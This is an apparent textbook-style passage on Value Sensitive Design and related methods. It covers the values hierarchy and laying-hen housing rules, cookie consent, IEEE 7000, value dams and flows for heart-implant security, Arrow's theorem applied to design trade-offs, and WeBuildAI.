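| In millions of homes worldwide | 0% | 47% | 40% | 50% |
| Recording the picture | 53% | 79% | 60% | 93% |

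Men objected much less when they were watching than when others could watch them, while women's answers were nearly the same in both positions. Men who only imagined the screen objected about as often as men on the plaza. This suggests that people may be poor at predicting how they will judge a technology once they are enjoying it. If the team had tested the screen only on male office workers, it would have found almost no objection except to recording. But each column represents only 15 people, and 90% of the interviewees were aged 18 to 25, so the exact percentages mean little.

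Friedman and colleagues suggest that women feel more vulnerable, especially to physical harm such as stalking, and that this concern persists whether they are on camera or watching the video. The survey of passers-by also found that women objected more often than men. The researchers saw this difference only because they compared the sexes instead of treating passers-by as a single group. They searched 1,574 papers on human-computer interaction from 2000 to 2004 and found 32 with empirical results on privacy, none of which analysed gender.

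Asking for reasons also showed that part of what looked like a concern about privacy was a concern about safety. This explained why, among people whose answers varied between places, 80% objected to showing the picture in a single apartment near the campus but only 66% objected to showing it in thousands of homes in the city. One interviewee found a viewer in Tokyo less creepy than one on the nearby avenue, because the viewer in Tokyo could not come to the plaza.

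### Objections and replies

In *What Values in Design?* (2011), the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that VSD lacks a clear method for identifying stakeholders and treats what people value as if it were what is right. She thought VSD needed an ethical theory to tell the two apart. A later paper, *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, still lists among VSD's main problems that designers follow stakeholders' values without asking whether people ought to hold them.

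In the plaza study, about three quarters of the passers-by accepted the live picture in an office with a window. This doesn't establish that the installation was acceptable, because the remaining quarter also appeared on the screen without having agreed to it. A survey can measure how many people object, but a team needs a moral argument to decide how many objections are too many.

Friedman and colleagues had already warned in 2006 that facts about what people want do not settle what is right. Their cookie project took its criteria from research ethics, so its standard did not depend on what users said. Friedman and Hendry let each project choose its own ethical theory. That gives the project a basis for moving from what people want to what is right, but a team that chooses its theory after the interviews can pick one that supports the design it already prefers. Naming the theory beforehand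 would reduce this risk.

Others would change the procedure. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* recommends that teams first ask which of the values at stake are moral ones, since moral values override the rest. Cost and user satisfaction would count only in trade-offs. Manders-Huits and Michael Zimmer proposed adding a "values advocate" to the design team. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a 2021 review, describes the advocate's role as both identifying values and deliberately building them into the product. Someone from the participatory design tradition might reasonably ask whether the people affected had any say in choosing the advocate.

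*Values as Lived Experience* (Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche, 2009) objects to ready-made lists of values, arguing that researchers with a list tend to see a situation in its terms and miss the values people there live by. It argues that researchers should identify values through fieldwork instead. Friedman and colleagues reply that a list helps newcomers and makes it easier to bring up values in companies that rarely discuss them. They accept that a list can make the values on it seem more important than others, so they recommend using it alongside interviews and stories from stakeholders.

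VSD's critics include one of its founders, Borning, who wrote with Michael Muller in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012) that VSD claimed too much and that this was discouraging others from using it. They wanted researchers to soften the claim that some values are universal, explain where lists of values come from, let readers hear more from participants, and state their own backgrounds and views.

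In 2006 Friedman and colleagues held that all cultures share certain values but express them differently. Inuit families in an igloo, for instance, have customs that protect privacy without separate rooms. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Friedman and Hendry later declined to say definitively whether values are universal. Some researchers also began to describe their own backgrounds. A team working on records of the Rwanda tribunal reported that its North American members included designers, lawyers and technologists, that its Rwandan members were counsellors and interpreters with experience of post-conflict healing, and that the work was independent of the Rwandan government. Such a statement helps readers look for bias but does not remove it.

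### Do ethical theories change which values people find?

Bednar and Spiekermann tested whether ethical theory helps people to find values, as Manders-Huits's criticism implies it should. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, they report an experiment with 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve students analysed a fictional app for bicycle couriers, 24 a fictional smart teddy bear, and 35, working in pairs, a real telemedicine service. After lectures on three ethical theories, every student answered three questions in the same order:

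1. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences: what could follow from widespread use of the product?
2. Virtue ethics, which is concerned with good character: which virtues or vices could the product encourage?
3. Deontology, which is concerned with duty: which personal principles, fit to be universal laws, would it support or harm?

The students produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. They came up with 583 of these using utilitarianism, 386 using virtue ethics and 295 using deontology, though the number of different values was similar for all three. Under utilitarianism, students often named familiar aims such as health, privacy and productivity. Under virtue ethics, they considered whether a child with a constant digital companion might become less courageous. Deontology produced the highest share of values that are good in themselves, such as freedom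 and equality.

Some of this follows from the questions, since asking people for virtues leads them to list virtues. Students considered deontology last, when they may have been tired or had already used their best ideas. But an earlier pilot that gave each theory to a different group ranked the three in the same order by number of ideas. The experiment had no group that looked for values without a theory, so it cannot show that theory works better than ordinary brainstorming.

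None of the three theories prompted many social or environmental ideas. About half of the ideas concerned the good of individuals and only about a tenth were social, so a team may not think of collective agency unprompted. Environmental values were almost absent. Nobody mentioned environmental sustainability for the telemedicine service, although it is on VSD's standard list and in a review of 84 AI guidelines that Bednar and Spiekermann used for comparison. A team could look for values in the field first and then use a list to check for omissions, which seems a better use of lists than the one Le Dantec and colleagues criticised.

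### Would two teams find the same people and values?

The procedure largely meets the first condition for a transferable practice, since a newcomer can follow written instructions for most of it. Trained coders also reach similar results in one part of it, interpreting interviews. For the plaza study, a second trained person recoded 24 of the 120 interviews. Agreement was 0.92 for interviewees' judgements and 0.82 for their reasons, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers published their 36-page *Coding Manual for "The Watcher and The Watched"* so that others could use and modify it.

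Two teams that agree on how to read an interview might still interview different people or look for different values. The telemedicine exercise gives a rough idea of how much they might differ. When Bednar and Spiekermann's students considered consequences, only half of the teams named privacy, although the service put medical consultations online, so two teams picked at random would both have named it only about a quarter of the time. Professionals who had interviewed real patients might agree more often. But Umbrello (2018) points out that moral intuitions are open to cognitive bias, particularly about technologies that are new, complicated or politically charged, so experience may not be enough.

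Some evidence suggests that the methods work elsewhere. Researchers repeated the plaza interviews in Sweden, although Friedman was one of them. The students in Bednar and Spiekermann's experiment were in Austria.

The procedure's main weakness is that it has too few checks that a product can fail. If a team forgets the bus drivers, nothing in the method reveals the mistake. A company could add a check by publishing its list of stakeholders, with reasons for each exclusion, before design begins. If an omitted group then showed that the product would seriously affect it, the analysis would fail and the team would have to redo it.

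## Turning a value into a design requirement

Once a team knows whom its product affects and what those people value, it has to turn those values into design requirements, which name properties that someone can check in the finished product. An engineer cannot build or test "respect patients' privacy" until requirements settle which data an app may collect and how long it may keep them. The best-known way to turn values into requirements is the values hierarchy, which van de Poel proposed in *Translating values into design requirements* (2013).

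### The values hierarchy

The hierarchy is a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm applies a value to a certain kind of situation, usually as a goal for the design. The team works down the diagram by specification, which means adding detail about the case until it has a requirement it can test. In a henhouse, the value of animal welfare leads to the norm that hens should be able to rest on a perch, which leads to a requirement for 15 cm of perch per hen.

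In the other direction, each item exists for the sake of the one above it. The farmer installs the perch for the sake of rest, and rest matters for the sake of welfare. The relation runs only one way, and it ends at a value that people pursue for its own sake. Van de Poel points out that a team can also start at the bottom, by asking why the designers adopted each requirement of an existing design. The answers can reveal values that nobody wrote down.

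Before specifying a value, the team has to decide what the value means. Van de Poel gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app may collect more data, but it needs a screen where users choose who sees what and a database that records their choices. Privacy can also mean that information is shared only where people consider it appropriate, such as with a doctor but not an employer. The designers then have to establish the norms for sharing each kind of data and build them into the app.

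*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's report on one of van de Poel's lectures, criticises the three-level diagram for leaving out this choice and proposes a fourth level for it. That would be an improvement, because two teams using the three-level diagram can both write "privacy" in the top box and build very different apps without noticing that they disagree.

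According to van de Poel, each norm derived from a value must be an appropriate response to that value, and the norms together must be sufficient. To turn a norm into a requirement, the team must be more specific about the scope, the goal and the actions that will achieve it. In a set of lecture slides, van de Poel reduces adequacy to whether meeting the requirements counts as respecting the value.

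A hierarchy for biofuels in the same slides shows why sufficiency matters. One norm is that biofuels should not push up food prices, and one requirement under it is that the crop must be inedible. That requirement is not enough on its own, because farmers could plant an inedible crop on former wheat fields and bread would still cost more. The hierarchy therefore includes another requirement, that the crop must not compete for farmland or other inputs.

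None of these steps is a deduction, because a person can agree that hens need enough living space and reject any particular number of square centimetres without contradiction. The number depends on facts about hens and on a judgement about how much is enough. An argument for a value therefore does not automatically justify the requirements below it. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, use the hierarchy to turn the value of doing no harm into requirements for AI, and stress that no route from value to requirement is exclusive or exhaustive.

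The diagram still helps people find where they disagree. Stakeholders arguing about an app may discover that they have the same idea of privacy and accept the same norms, and disagree only about whether to delete records after one month or twelve.

### From animal welfare to a cage

Van de Poel's main example is the housing of laying hens. Manufacturers designed the battery cage for economic efficiency, with requirements such as the number of eggs per hen and the amount of feed per egg. As concern for the hens grew, regulators needed to know what welfare meant for a chicken. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, supplied much of the answer when they found that hens have strong drives to lay eggs in a nest, peck and scratch at the ground, bathe in dust and perch.

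From 1988, European rules required at least 450 cm² of floor for each hen in a new cage. *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (Council of the European Union, 1999) raised the minimum to 550 cm² from 2003, still less than a sheet of A4 paper, and banned these bare cages from 2012. Farmers may now use either "enriched" cages or cage-free housing, each with its own requirements.

| Norm | Enriched cages | Cage-free housing |
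|---|---|---|
| Enough living space | 750 cm² per hen, of which 600 cm² usable | At most 9 hens per m² of usable area, or about 1,111 cm² each |
| A place to lay eggs | A nest | One nest for every 7 hens, or 1 m² of shared nest for up to 120 |
| Scratching and dustbathing | Litter that allows pecking and scratching | 250 cm² of littered area per hen, over at least a third of the floor |
| Rest on a perch | 15 cm of perch per hen | 15 cm of perch per hen |

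An inspector can check most of this with a tape measure. But European law has defined "enough living space" as 450, 550, 750 and about 1,111 cm², and the last two figures apply at the same time to the same species. The figures differ partly because extra space costs farmers money. The rules for enriched cages also set no minimum area for litter and do not mention dustbathing, so a cage can pass inspection with very little room to dustbathe.

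In *Designing complex and sustainable agricultural production systems* (Groot Koerkamp and Bos, 2008), a Dutch team calculated the space a hen needs from its behaviour. They used more than 1,000 scientific statements about hens to work out how much room each activity takes and how far hens do the same thing at the same time. Their total was 2,214 cm² per hen, twice the cage-free minimum and nearly three times the figure for enriched cages. This total also depends on the team's choices, such as giving each activity its own area. It would have been smaller if they had let hens rest and scratch on the same floor.

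Groot Koerkamp and Bos also found that citizens disagreed about what welfare is. In day-long sessions with three groups of six to eight people, a group with traditional values wanted respectful care of the kind they associated with old-fashioned farms. A more cosmopolitan group wanted hens to have a dynamic life with enough privacy, much as they wanted for themselves. The project produced two designs. The Roundel is a round building that protects hens from foxes and wild birds and has no outdoor run, while the Plantation opens onto fruit trees, willows and maize. Both meet the hens' behavioural needs, and the choice between them depends largely on whether a person values safety or exploration more.

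The hierarchy doesn't help designers decide whether to build a cage at all. Someone at van de Poel's Delft lecture asked whether designers who care about animal welfare should refuse to design one, and he agreed that the question was morally important but said his approach did not cover it. Campaigners have pressed the question for years. In its *Position note on enriched cages* (2024), Compassion in World Farming calls the enriched cage only a marginal improvement on the barren one. Nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition against cages, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed the deadline. The EU's General Court ruled on 25 November 2026 that the Commission had failed in its duty by not giving citizens a new timetable, Økologisk Nu reports in *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026).

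Requirements are also hard to withdraw once people have invested in meeting them, so a design team that accepts a weak one may be stuck with it for decades. Eurogroup for Animals' *Optimising Laying Hens Welfare* (2021) reports that some EU countries invested heavily in enriched cages because the law still allowed them. In 2025 these cages held about 135.2 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU flock. The Commission is expected to present a draft law on 9 December 2026. A leaked版 version, described in FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026), would give existing cage farms another 12 years to convert.

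### Informed consent in the browser

Software teams face the same problem with values such as informed consent, which serves privacy, autonomy and trust. In the cookie project, Friedman and colleagues defined informed consent by six criteria, including minimal distraction, and added three mechanisms to the Mozilla browser, namely a cookie sidebar, information on demand, and controls on demand. The table matches these mechanisms with the criteria they appear to serve.

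| Criterion | What it demands | Mozilla redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Accurate information about likely benefits and harms | A sidebar entry for each new cookie, red if it came from a third party and green otherwise |
| Comprehension | The user interprets that information correctly | Explanations of the particular cookie and of cookies in general |
| Voluntariness | Nobody controls or coerces the choice | None |
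| Competence | The user has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities to consent | None |
| Agreement | A clear opportunity to accept or decline, and to withdraw later | A cookie manager that opens when the user clicks an entry |
| Minimal distraction | Consent does not unduly interrupt what the user is doing | A sidebar that the user can ignore |

The criteria were specific enough to show what was wrong with the browsers of 1999. Neither Netscape Navigator nor Internet Explorer explained the harms and benefits of a particular cookie. Both could alert users when a site wanted to store a cookie, but not when or why it wanted to use one. Internet Explorer users who objected to third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time.

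The table's last column has gaps because a browser cannot stop a website from turning away people who decline its cookies, and cannot tell whether the person using it is a child. These gaps mean the redesign would not pass the sufficiency test on its own, since consent is not voluntary when a website refuses entry to anyone who withholds it.

Friedman and colleagues do not report that any released browser included their redesign. Browser makers eventually changed their defaults, mostly by blocking cookies rather than asking for consent. Firefox, which grew out of Mozilla, began blocking known tracking cookies for all users in 2019. Apple's Safari has blocked all third-party cookies since 2020. Google planned to remove them from Chrome but abandoned the plan.

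In Europe, the law made websites responsible for obtaining consent. A 2009 amendment to the EU's privacy rules required consent for cookies that a site doesn't strictly need, and the General Data Protection Regulation tightened the definition of consent in 2018. Websites added banners to request it. Because each site has its own banner, people see the same question many times a day, and many click whatever makes it go away. Friedman and colleagues had added minimal distraction to their criteria to prevent this.

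Some companies also made refusal harder than acceptance. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people refuse with a single click and requiring websites to respect preferences set once in the browser, which is where the Mozilla team had put the choice.

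### IEEE 7000 and Value-Based Engineering

A team can draw up a values hierarchy without keeping any record of it. The standard IEEE 7000-2021 is meant to make this work auditable. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which also develops the Wi-Fi standards, published it, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022. Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business helped lead the group that wrote it, and her approach, Value-Based Engineering, puts the standard into practice.

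The standard divides the work into five processes:

1. **Concept and context:** the team describes what the system will do, where people will use it, whom it affects and which outside partners and data flows it relies on.
2. **Values:** the team asks stakeholders about likely benefits and harms, groups the answers under core values and ranks them with the company's management.
3. **Ethical requirements:** the team turns the ranked values into "ethical value requirements", which state what the system or the organisation must do to respect each value.
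4. **Risk-based design:** the team considers how the system could violate each of these requirements and chooses features or controls to prevent it.
5. **Transparency:** throughout the project, the team records its decisions and shares suitable information with stakeholders.

Value-Based Engineering identifies values using the questions about consequences, virtues and duties that Spiekermann and Kathrin Bednar gave to students in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*. Its main record, the Value Register, links each value to the requirements that serve it. A team building a telemedicine service, for example, might enter privacy as a core value and the confidentiality of the consultation as the aspect at stake. Below these it could enter a requirement that only doctor and patient can follow the conversation, and then a technical requirement for end-to-end encryption.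 If an engineer later proposes dropping the encryption to save money, anyone with access to the register can see which value is at risk.

Some of these requirements apply to people rather than code. A hospital could encrypt every video call and still let a receptionist read the doctor's notes, so the register might also contain a rule about who may open them. Room for such rules is an advantage over the plain hierarchy, which engineers tend to apply only to the product.

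A company conforms to the standard by carrying out its processes and producing the results and records they require. An auditor can check whether the company consulted stakeholders, whether each important value has requirements, and whether someone assessed the risks. A certificate would not mean that the product is private or fair, because the standard sets no minimum level of privacy and a company can conform even if it writes itself easy requirements. Accessibility standards are stricter in this respect, because they set levels that the product itself must reach.

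The standard also lets the company choose which stakeholders to consult and gives its management the final say on which values come first. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, though it is better documented than usual. A works council or regulator with access to the register could use it to challenge the company's decisions, but the standard gives neither a right to stop the project.

There is little evidence about the results of these methods. In the thesis *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, Winkler (2023) counts more than 18 frameworks for bringing values into design, some of which are claimed to produce ethical and innovative products. Researchers typically support such claims with case studies. Winkler notes that nobody had developed the same software in parallel to compare the results. Spiekermann supervised the thesis and van de Poel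 was one of its examiners, so the criticism comes from within the field. As a partial remedy, Winkler proposes rating the requirements themselves for ethical and innovative potential, which a team can do before writing any software.

IEEE 7000 therefore meets the first condition for a transferable practice, a written procedure, more fully than most methods in either tradition. It only partly provides a test the product can fail, because the product's own makers write the requirements it is tested against.

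### When a product meets its requirements but not the value

The typical failure in this work is a product that passes every test but doesn't protect the intended value. *The 10 Principles of Value*, a chapter on Value-Based Engineering, gives the example of airport body scanners. Suppose the checkpoint screen shows only a privacy-friendly outline of each passenger, as required, but the airport sells the full-resolution nude images to data brokers. If the engineers wrote a requirement only for the screen, the scanner would still pass their tests.

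Sometimes the requirement covers only one cause of a problem. Cage-free housing gives hens more room, but according to Compassion in Food Business' *Welfare of Hens in Cage-free Systems* (2024), they can still suffer from feather pecking and broken keel bones. In other cases people change their behaviour in response to the product. Efficient light bulbs saved less energy than their designers expected, because people began to use more lamps in more places.

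A metric may also capture only part of the value it stands for. Van de Poel argues that many of the metrics computer scientists use to test algorithms for fairness have no clear connection to a philosophical idea of justice, and that they don't measure whether the procedure was fair or gave people proper recognition. A lender could equalise its approval rates for men and women and still refuse to tell rejected applicants why. Van de Poel would keep using metrics, but he recommends starting from a broad list of fairness concerns in the particular setting, then moving back and forth between the idea of fairness and the measures until they fit.

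Teams can catch some of these failures before they build anything. One member tries to invent a product that meets every requirement on the list but still violates the value, such as a biofuel made from an inedible crop grown on good farmland. If they succeed, the list is not sufficient. The exercise takes about an hour and works best when done by someone the product could harm, because designers tend to think their own requirements are complete.

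Other failures appear only in use. Van de Poel advises teams to test whether a prototype realises the intended value when people use it properly, then when they use it in unexpected ways, and to keep monitoring after release. To do this, the team needs a measure of the value that is separate from the requirement. Farm inspectors have such a measure in the Welfare Quality protocol, which covers the condition of the birds as well as the building. A farm with the right number of perches would meet the requirement but score badly if its hens had lost half their feathers. *Welfare Quality® assessment protocol for laying hens* (Van Niekerk, Gunnink and Van Reenen) reports results from 122 farms and describes work to simplify the protocol and combine its measurements into scores.

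A website could test its consent banner by asking a sample of visitors, a few minutes after they click "accept", what they agreed to and whether they could have refused. If most don't know, the banner has failed on disclosure or comprehension, however many people clicked the button.

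## Choosing when values conflict

A team that has written requirements for several values may find that no design meets them all. Requiring a password to change a heart implant's settings stops strangers from tampering with it, but also stops an emergency doctor who lacks the password from adjusting it. VSD researchers call this a value tension, and Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) count such tensions among the field's eight grand challenges. VSD's method for choosing between designs in these cases is called value dams and flows.

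### Value dams and flows

The team lists options, which may be technical features or rules about how people use the system, and asks stakeholders about each one. It first removes the dams, which are options that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose. From what remains, it favours the options that many stakeholders like, called flows.

The method gives opposition more weight than approval because a few determined opponents can stop a system from working. If a tenth of a company's staff refuse to use a shared calendar, nobody can rely on it to arrange meetings. A dam can also lead a team to leave something out. In the project on phone apps for monitoring teenagers, researchers used the method to work out when an app should not collect certain data or pass it to parents.

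Friedman and colleagues report that projects have set the threshold for a small share at roughly 7 to 10%, but they call the right figure an open research question.

### Security for heart implants

Many pacemakers and implanted defibrillators communicate by radio, so doctors can adjust them from a few metres away and home monitors can send reports to the clinic. In 2008 researchers showed that someone with cheap home-made equipment could change the settings of one defibrillator, make it deliver a large shock or read the patient's data. They thought the risk to patients was low at the time but expected it to grow as the radios' range increased.

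*Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) reports on 13 interviews with patients at a Boston heart clinic about possible defences. The patients were aged 41 to 80, and most had lived with an implant for years. Each handled mock-ups of eight systems, then named the ones they liked, the ones they disliked and any they would choose to use. The researchers could not classify two patients' ratings, which left 11.

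| Mock-up | How it controls access | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical alert bracelet | Staff read a password engraved on the back | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Visible tattoo | Staff scan a password tattooed as a barcode | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Ultraviolet tattoo | The same, in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Basic wristband | Blocks strangers while the patient wears it, and opens access when removed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
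| Emergency wristband | The same, with an alarm near strong magnets and automatic calls to 911 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Customised wristband | The basic wristband with an extra such as a watch | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-opening implant | The implant opens access when it detects an emergency | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Proximity device | Staff hold it against the patient's body | 3 | 0 | 3 |

No patient disliked the proximity device, though only 27% liked it. More patients liked the emergency wristband (45%), but 27% disliked it. The visible tattoo did worst, with 55% against it.

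If every dislike counts towards a dam, the usual threshold rules out every mock-up except the proximity device, because at least two patients (18%) disliked each of the others. The hospital would then give everyone a system that most of them did not particularly like.

Denning and colleagues instead looked for a set of systems to offer together. They started with the proximity device, so that every patient had at least one option they did not dislike, and then looked for systems that appealed to different people. The self-opening implant had fairly good ratings, but patients who rated it highly tended to rate the proximity device highly too (a correlation of 0.51), so adding it would have helped few more patients. Ratings of the emergency wristband were almost unrelated to those of the proximity device. With these two on offer, 7 of the 11 patients had a system they liked. Adding the ultraviolet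 tattoo raised this to 9, because both patients who liked it liked neither of the others. The remaining two patients liked none of the eight systems.

Three patients disliked the ultraviolet tattoo, as many as disliked the bracelet, so the strict method would have removed the tattoo. Keeping it in the set makes sense if a dam is meant to protect people from a system they cannot avoid, because patients who hate tattoos could choose another option.

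But offering a choice creates problems, including for patients who are happy with the most common system. Emergency staff would lose time working out which system an unconscious patient had. Hospitals would need equipment and training for all three, and manufacturers would have to get each one approved. Denning and colleagues list these problems as reasons a single system might still be better.

### Thresholds, small samples and strong objections

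The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 20%, the self-opening implant would remain alongside the proximity device. At 30%, the emergency wristband, the ultraviolet tattoo and the bracelet would also remain, even though nobody liked the bracelet.

The small sample makes the threshold still harder to interpret. One patient in 11 is 9%, so a single objection would rule out a design under a 7% threshold but not under a 10% threshold. That no patient objected to the proximity device is also weak evidence. If 10% of all heart patients disliked it, a random sample of 11 would still include no opponents about 31% of the time. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for firm statistics. They used the mock-ups mainly to find out what patients cared about, and did not present them as finished products.

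Another difficulty is that the patients did not rate how strongly they disliked each system. One Jewish patient associated a tattoo on the arm with a concentration camp and described immediate horror. Other patients complained that a wristband could catch on things or would need regular charging. Each of these reactions counts equally in the table. The 2010 study defined a dam by dislike, but the 2017 survey of methods defines it by strong objection. If the interviewers had asked which systems patients would refuse to use, perhaps none would have named the emergency wristband.

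Two careful teams could therefore take the same 11 sets of ratings and reach different conclusions, one recommending a single system and the other recommending five. This makes it harder to turn dams and flows into a transferable engineering practice. A team can reduce the problem by fixing the question, the threshold and the sample size before collecting answers, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance. A design the team likes could then clearly fail, an advantage that few other VSD methods offer.

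The patients' reasons were probably more useful than the totals. Denning and colleagues turned them into 11 criteria for future systems, such as not revealing a patient's condition to strangers and not needing frequent upkeep. The wristband ratings also suggested that extra features can make a design more appealing. Nobody liked the basic wristband, but five people liked a version that gave the same protection against attackers and added emergency features.

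### How medical staff changed the answer

In 2014, Denning, Kramer and colleagues reported in *CPS* on workshops with 24 people professionally involved in heart care, including cardiologists, nurses, an emergency physician, a device manufacturer's representative and a venture capitalist. The researchers dropped three of the earlier mock-ups and added a central database from which hospitals could get a temporary password.

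The staff preferred the emergency wristband, which 58% liked and 17% disliked. They liked that anyone could open access to the implant by taking the wristband off. Only 38% liked the proximity device, and 25% disliked it, partly because every hospital would need the equipment within reach in an emergency. Half the staff recommended against the ultraviolet tattoo, which was one of the three systems in the patients' set. They pointed out that blood or an injury might hide the tattoo, and that the password would be hard to change when the patient got a new implant.

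The two groups also disagreed about the self-opening implant. More patients liked it than disliked it, but more staff disliked it (42%) than liked it (38%). One participant noted that existing devices could not recognise some abnormal heart rhythms correctly, so an implant might fail to detect an emergency and block doctors' access.

Applying the method strictly to the staff's answers would rule out all six systems, because at least 17% disliked each one and at least 13% recommended against each. Denning and colleagues used looser standards, judging the emergency wristband the best match between the two groups and warning against the tattoo. This is a sensible reading of the results, but it relied on the researchers' judgement rather than a threshold.

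Staff and patients disagreed partly over the wristband's visibility. Staff liked it partly because an ambulance crew could see from it that the patient had an implant. Several patients objected to wearing anything that revealed their condition, and one compared the wristband to the Scarlet Letter. Denning and colleagues suggest that visible signs should be optional.

Pooling the answers would not have resolved this fairly, because twice as many staff as patients took part. The method has no rule for how much each group should count, so a team has to set the weights itself and defend them.

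### Arrow's theorem in design

Engineers often try to settle conflicts between values by ranking every design on each value and combining the rankings. Van de Poel, drawing on work by the philosopher Maarten Franssen, explains why no general procedure of this kind can be fully satisfactory. Franssen argued in 2005 that a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 applies equally to design, with values in place of voters.

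Suppose a team ranks three designs from best to worst on three values. The order is A, B, C on security; B, C, A on emergency access; and C, A, B on comfort. A beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so whichever design the team picks, another is better on most of the values.

Arrow showed that the trouble goes beyond counting majorities. With at least two values and three designs, no procedure that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

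- It works whatever the rankings happen to be.
- It produces a complete and consistent order, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- If every value ranks A above B, so does the overall order.
- The order of A and B does not depend on whether C is available.
- No single value always decides the result.

Some conflicts can still be resolved despite the theorem. If the rankings agree well enough, one design may be the obvious winner. A team can also avoid the theorem's limits by measuring more than rank, for instance how much better one design is than another, in units that can be compared across values. Those units are hard to justify, because a designer would have to explain how much loss of freedom is as bad as a given increase in the risk of death.

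### Ways to handle the conflict

Van de Poel compares six approaches, three of which require some way of comparing values with each other. In cost-benefit analysis, the team converts every value into money, often by asking people what they would pay. The answers can depend on how the question is framed, since people tend to offer less to preserve a piece of nature than they would demand as compensation for losing it. In a direct trade-off, the team decides how much of one value makes up for a loss of another, without converting them into money. Under the maximin rule, the team chooses the design whose worst score on any value is least bad. A seat belt designer using this rule would have to judge whether the poor safety of an ordinary belt is worse than the loss of freedom from a car that will not start until the driver buckles up.

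Some trade-offs seem wrong however much is gained. Someone who would betray a friend for a large enough sum has arguably misunderstood friendship. Van de Poel suggests that moral obligations can set minimum levels for such values, and that trade-offs become acceptable only above those levels.

A team can avoid comparing values by setting a threshold for each one and accepting any design that meets them all. When governments banned the refrigerant CFC 12 for damaging the ozone layer, engineers looked for a substitute that was acceptable on toxicity, flammability and how long it stayed in the atmosphere. Of the candidates van de Poel considers, only HFC 134a met all three thresholds. But thresholds can exclude a design that falls slightly short on one value and is far better on another.

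Environmental groups thought the threshold for the atmosphere was too lenient, because HFC 134a contributes strongly to global warming. Flammable refrigerants contribute much less, but they failed the safety threshold. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use one anyway. Engineers had taken safety to mean a refrigerant that does not burn. The solution was to consider the risk that the refrigerator might explode, which is what matters to a household and which good design can keep low even with a flammable refrigerant. A German certification body approved the product, and other European manufacturers followed.

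Redesign can also ease a conflict by creating a new option. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to dam the Eastern Scheldt estuary. Environmentalists and fishermen objected that a dam would destroy the estuary's tidal wildlife and fisheries. Raising the dikes would have kept the tides but probably given less protection. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would normally stay open and close only when a storm threatened. The barrier compromised on both flood safety and ecology, but it was a much better compromise than the dam or higher dikes.

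Van de Poel recommends combining these approaches. The team first rejects any design that violates a clear moral obligation, then looks for new designs, and finally makes trade-offs among the remaining designs. If nothing passes the first step, the team should consider not building the product, a possibility that the values hierarchy leaves out.

Van de Poel's moral minimums are better justified than a threshold of 7 or 10%. If it is wrong to make patients accept a tattoo that their religion forbids, it is wrong however few of them object. But he assumes a single designer who takes a moral point of view, and patients and doctors might disagree about which obligations are clear. Asking them is a good way to find obligations the designer has missed.

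### Changing company policy along with the software

Sometimes the best way to ease a conflict is to change the rules around a product. In the 2007 project that introduced dams and flows, Jessica Miller, Friedman and colleagues worked on CodeCOOP, a system through which employees of a large software company could share code and answer each other's questions. The project had to balance privacy, anonymity and reputation. Putting names on posts lets people earn credit for good answers but may embarrass someone who asks a basic question, while anonymous posts remove both the credit and the embarrassment.

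The team asked employees about one feature and one value at a time, because general questions about a value had been less useful. In Friedman and Hendry's example, people rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that they would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply. This scale measures how strongly people object, which the heart patients' ratings did not.

Software could settle only part of the conflict, because a company that runs the servers can usually find out who wrote what, even when names are hidden from colleagues. Employees who fear their questions will count against them in a performance review need a limit on what managers may do with the records. The CodeCOOP team therefore used dams and flows to refine both the system's features and company policy on the system.

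Policy can also undermine a well-designed feature. In 1992 the organisational researcher Wanda Orlikowski described a firm that introduced collaboration software while rewarding staff for competing with each other. Better software would not have given them a reason to share what they knew.

A new manager can withdraw a policy without changing any code, so employees are safer if the rule is in a collective agreement, like the Norwegian data agreement of 1975, or if the software makes the rule harder to break. For example, a system that deletes the names on questions after a month leaves managers with less information to misuse.

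### WeBuildAI

CodeCOOP's designers could settle a conflict once and build the result into the system, but other conflicts come up many times a day. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food and take it to organisations that serve people in need. A dispatcher has to choose which organisation receives each donation. Choosing a nearby one saves the volunteer time, but one further away may serve poorer people or have gone longer without a delivery.

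In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let a food charity's donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff design an algorithm to recommend who should receive donations. Interviews helped the researchers choose factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. Each participant then compared pairs of imaginary recipients and picked the one that should get the food. From these choices, a machine-learning program estimated how much weight the participant gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then decide whether those rules or the machine-learning model represented them better.

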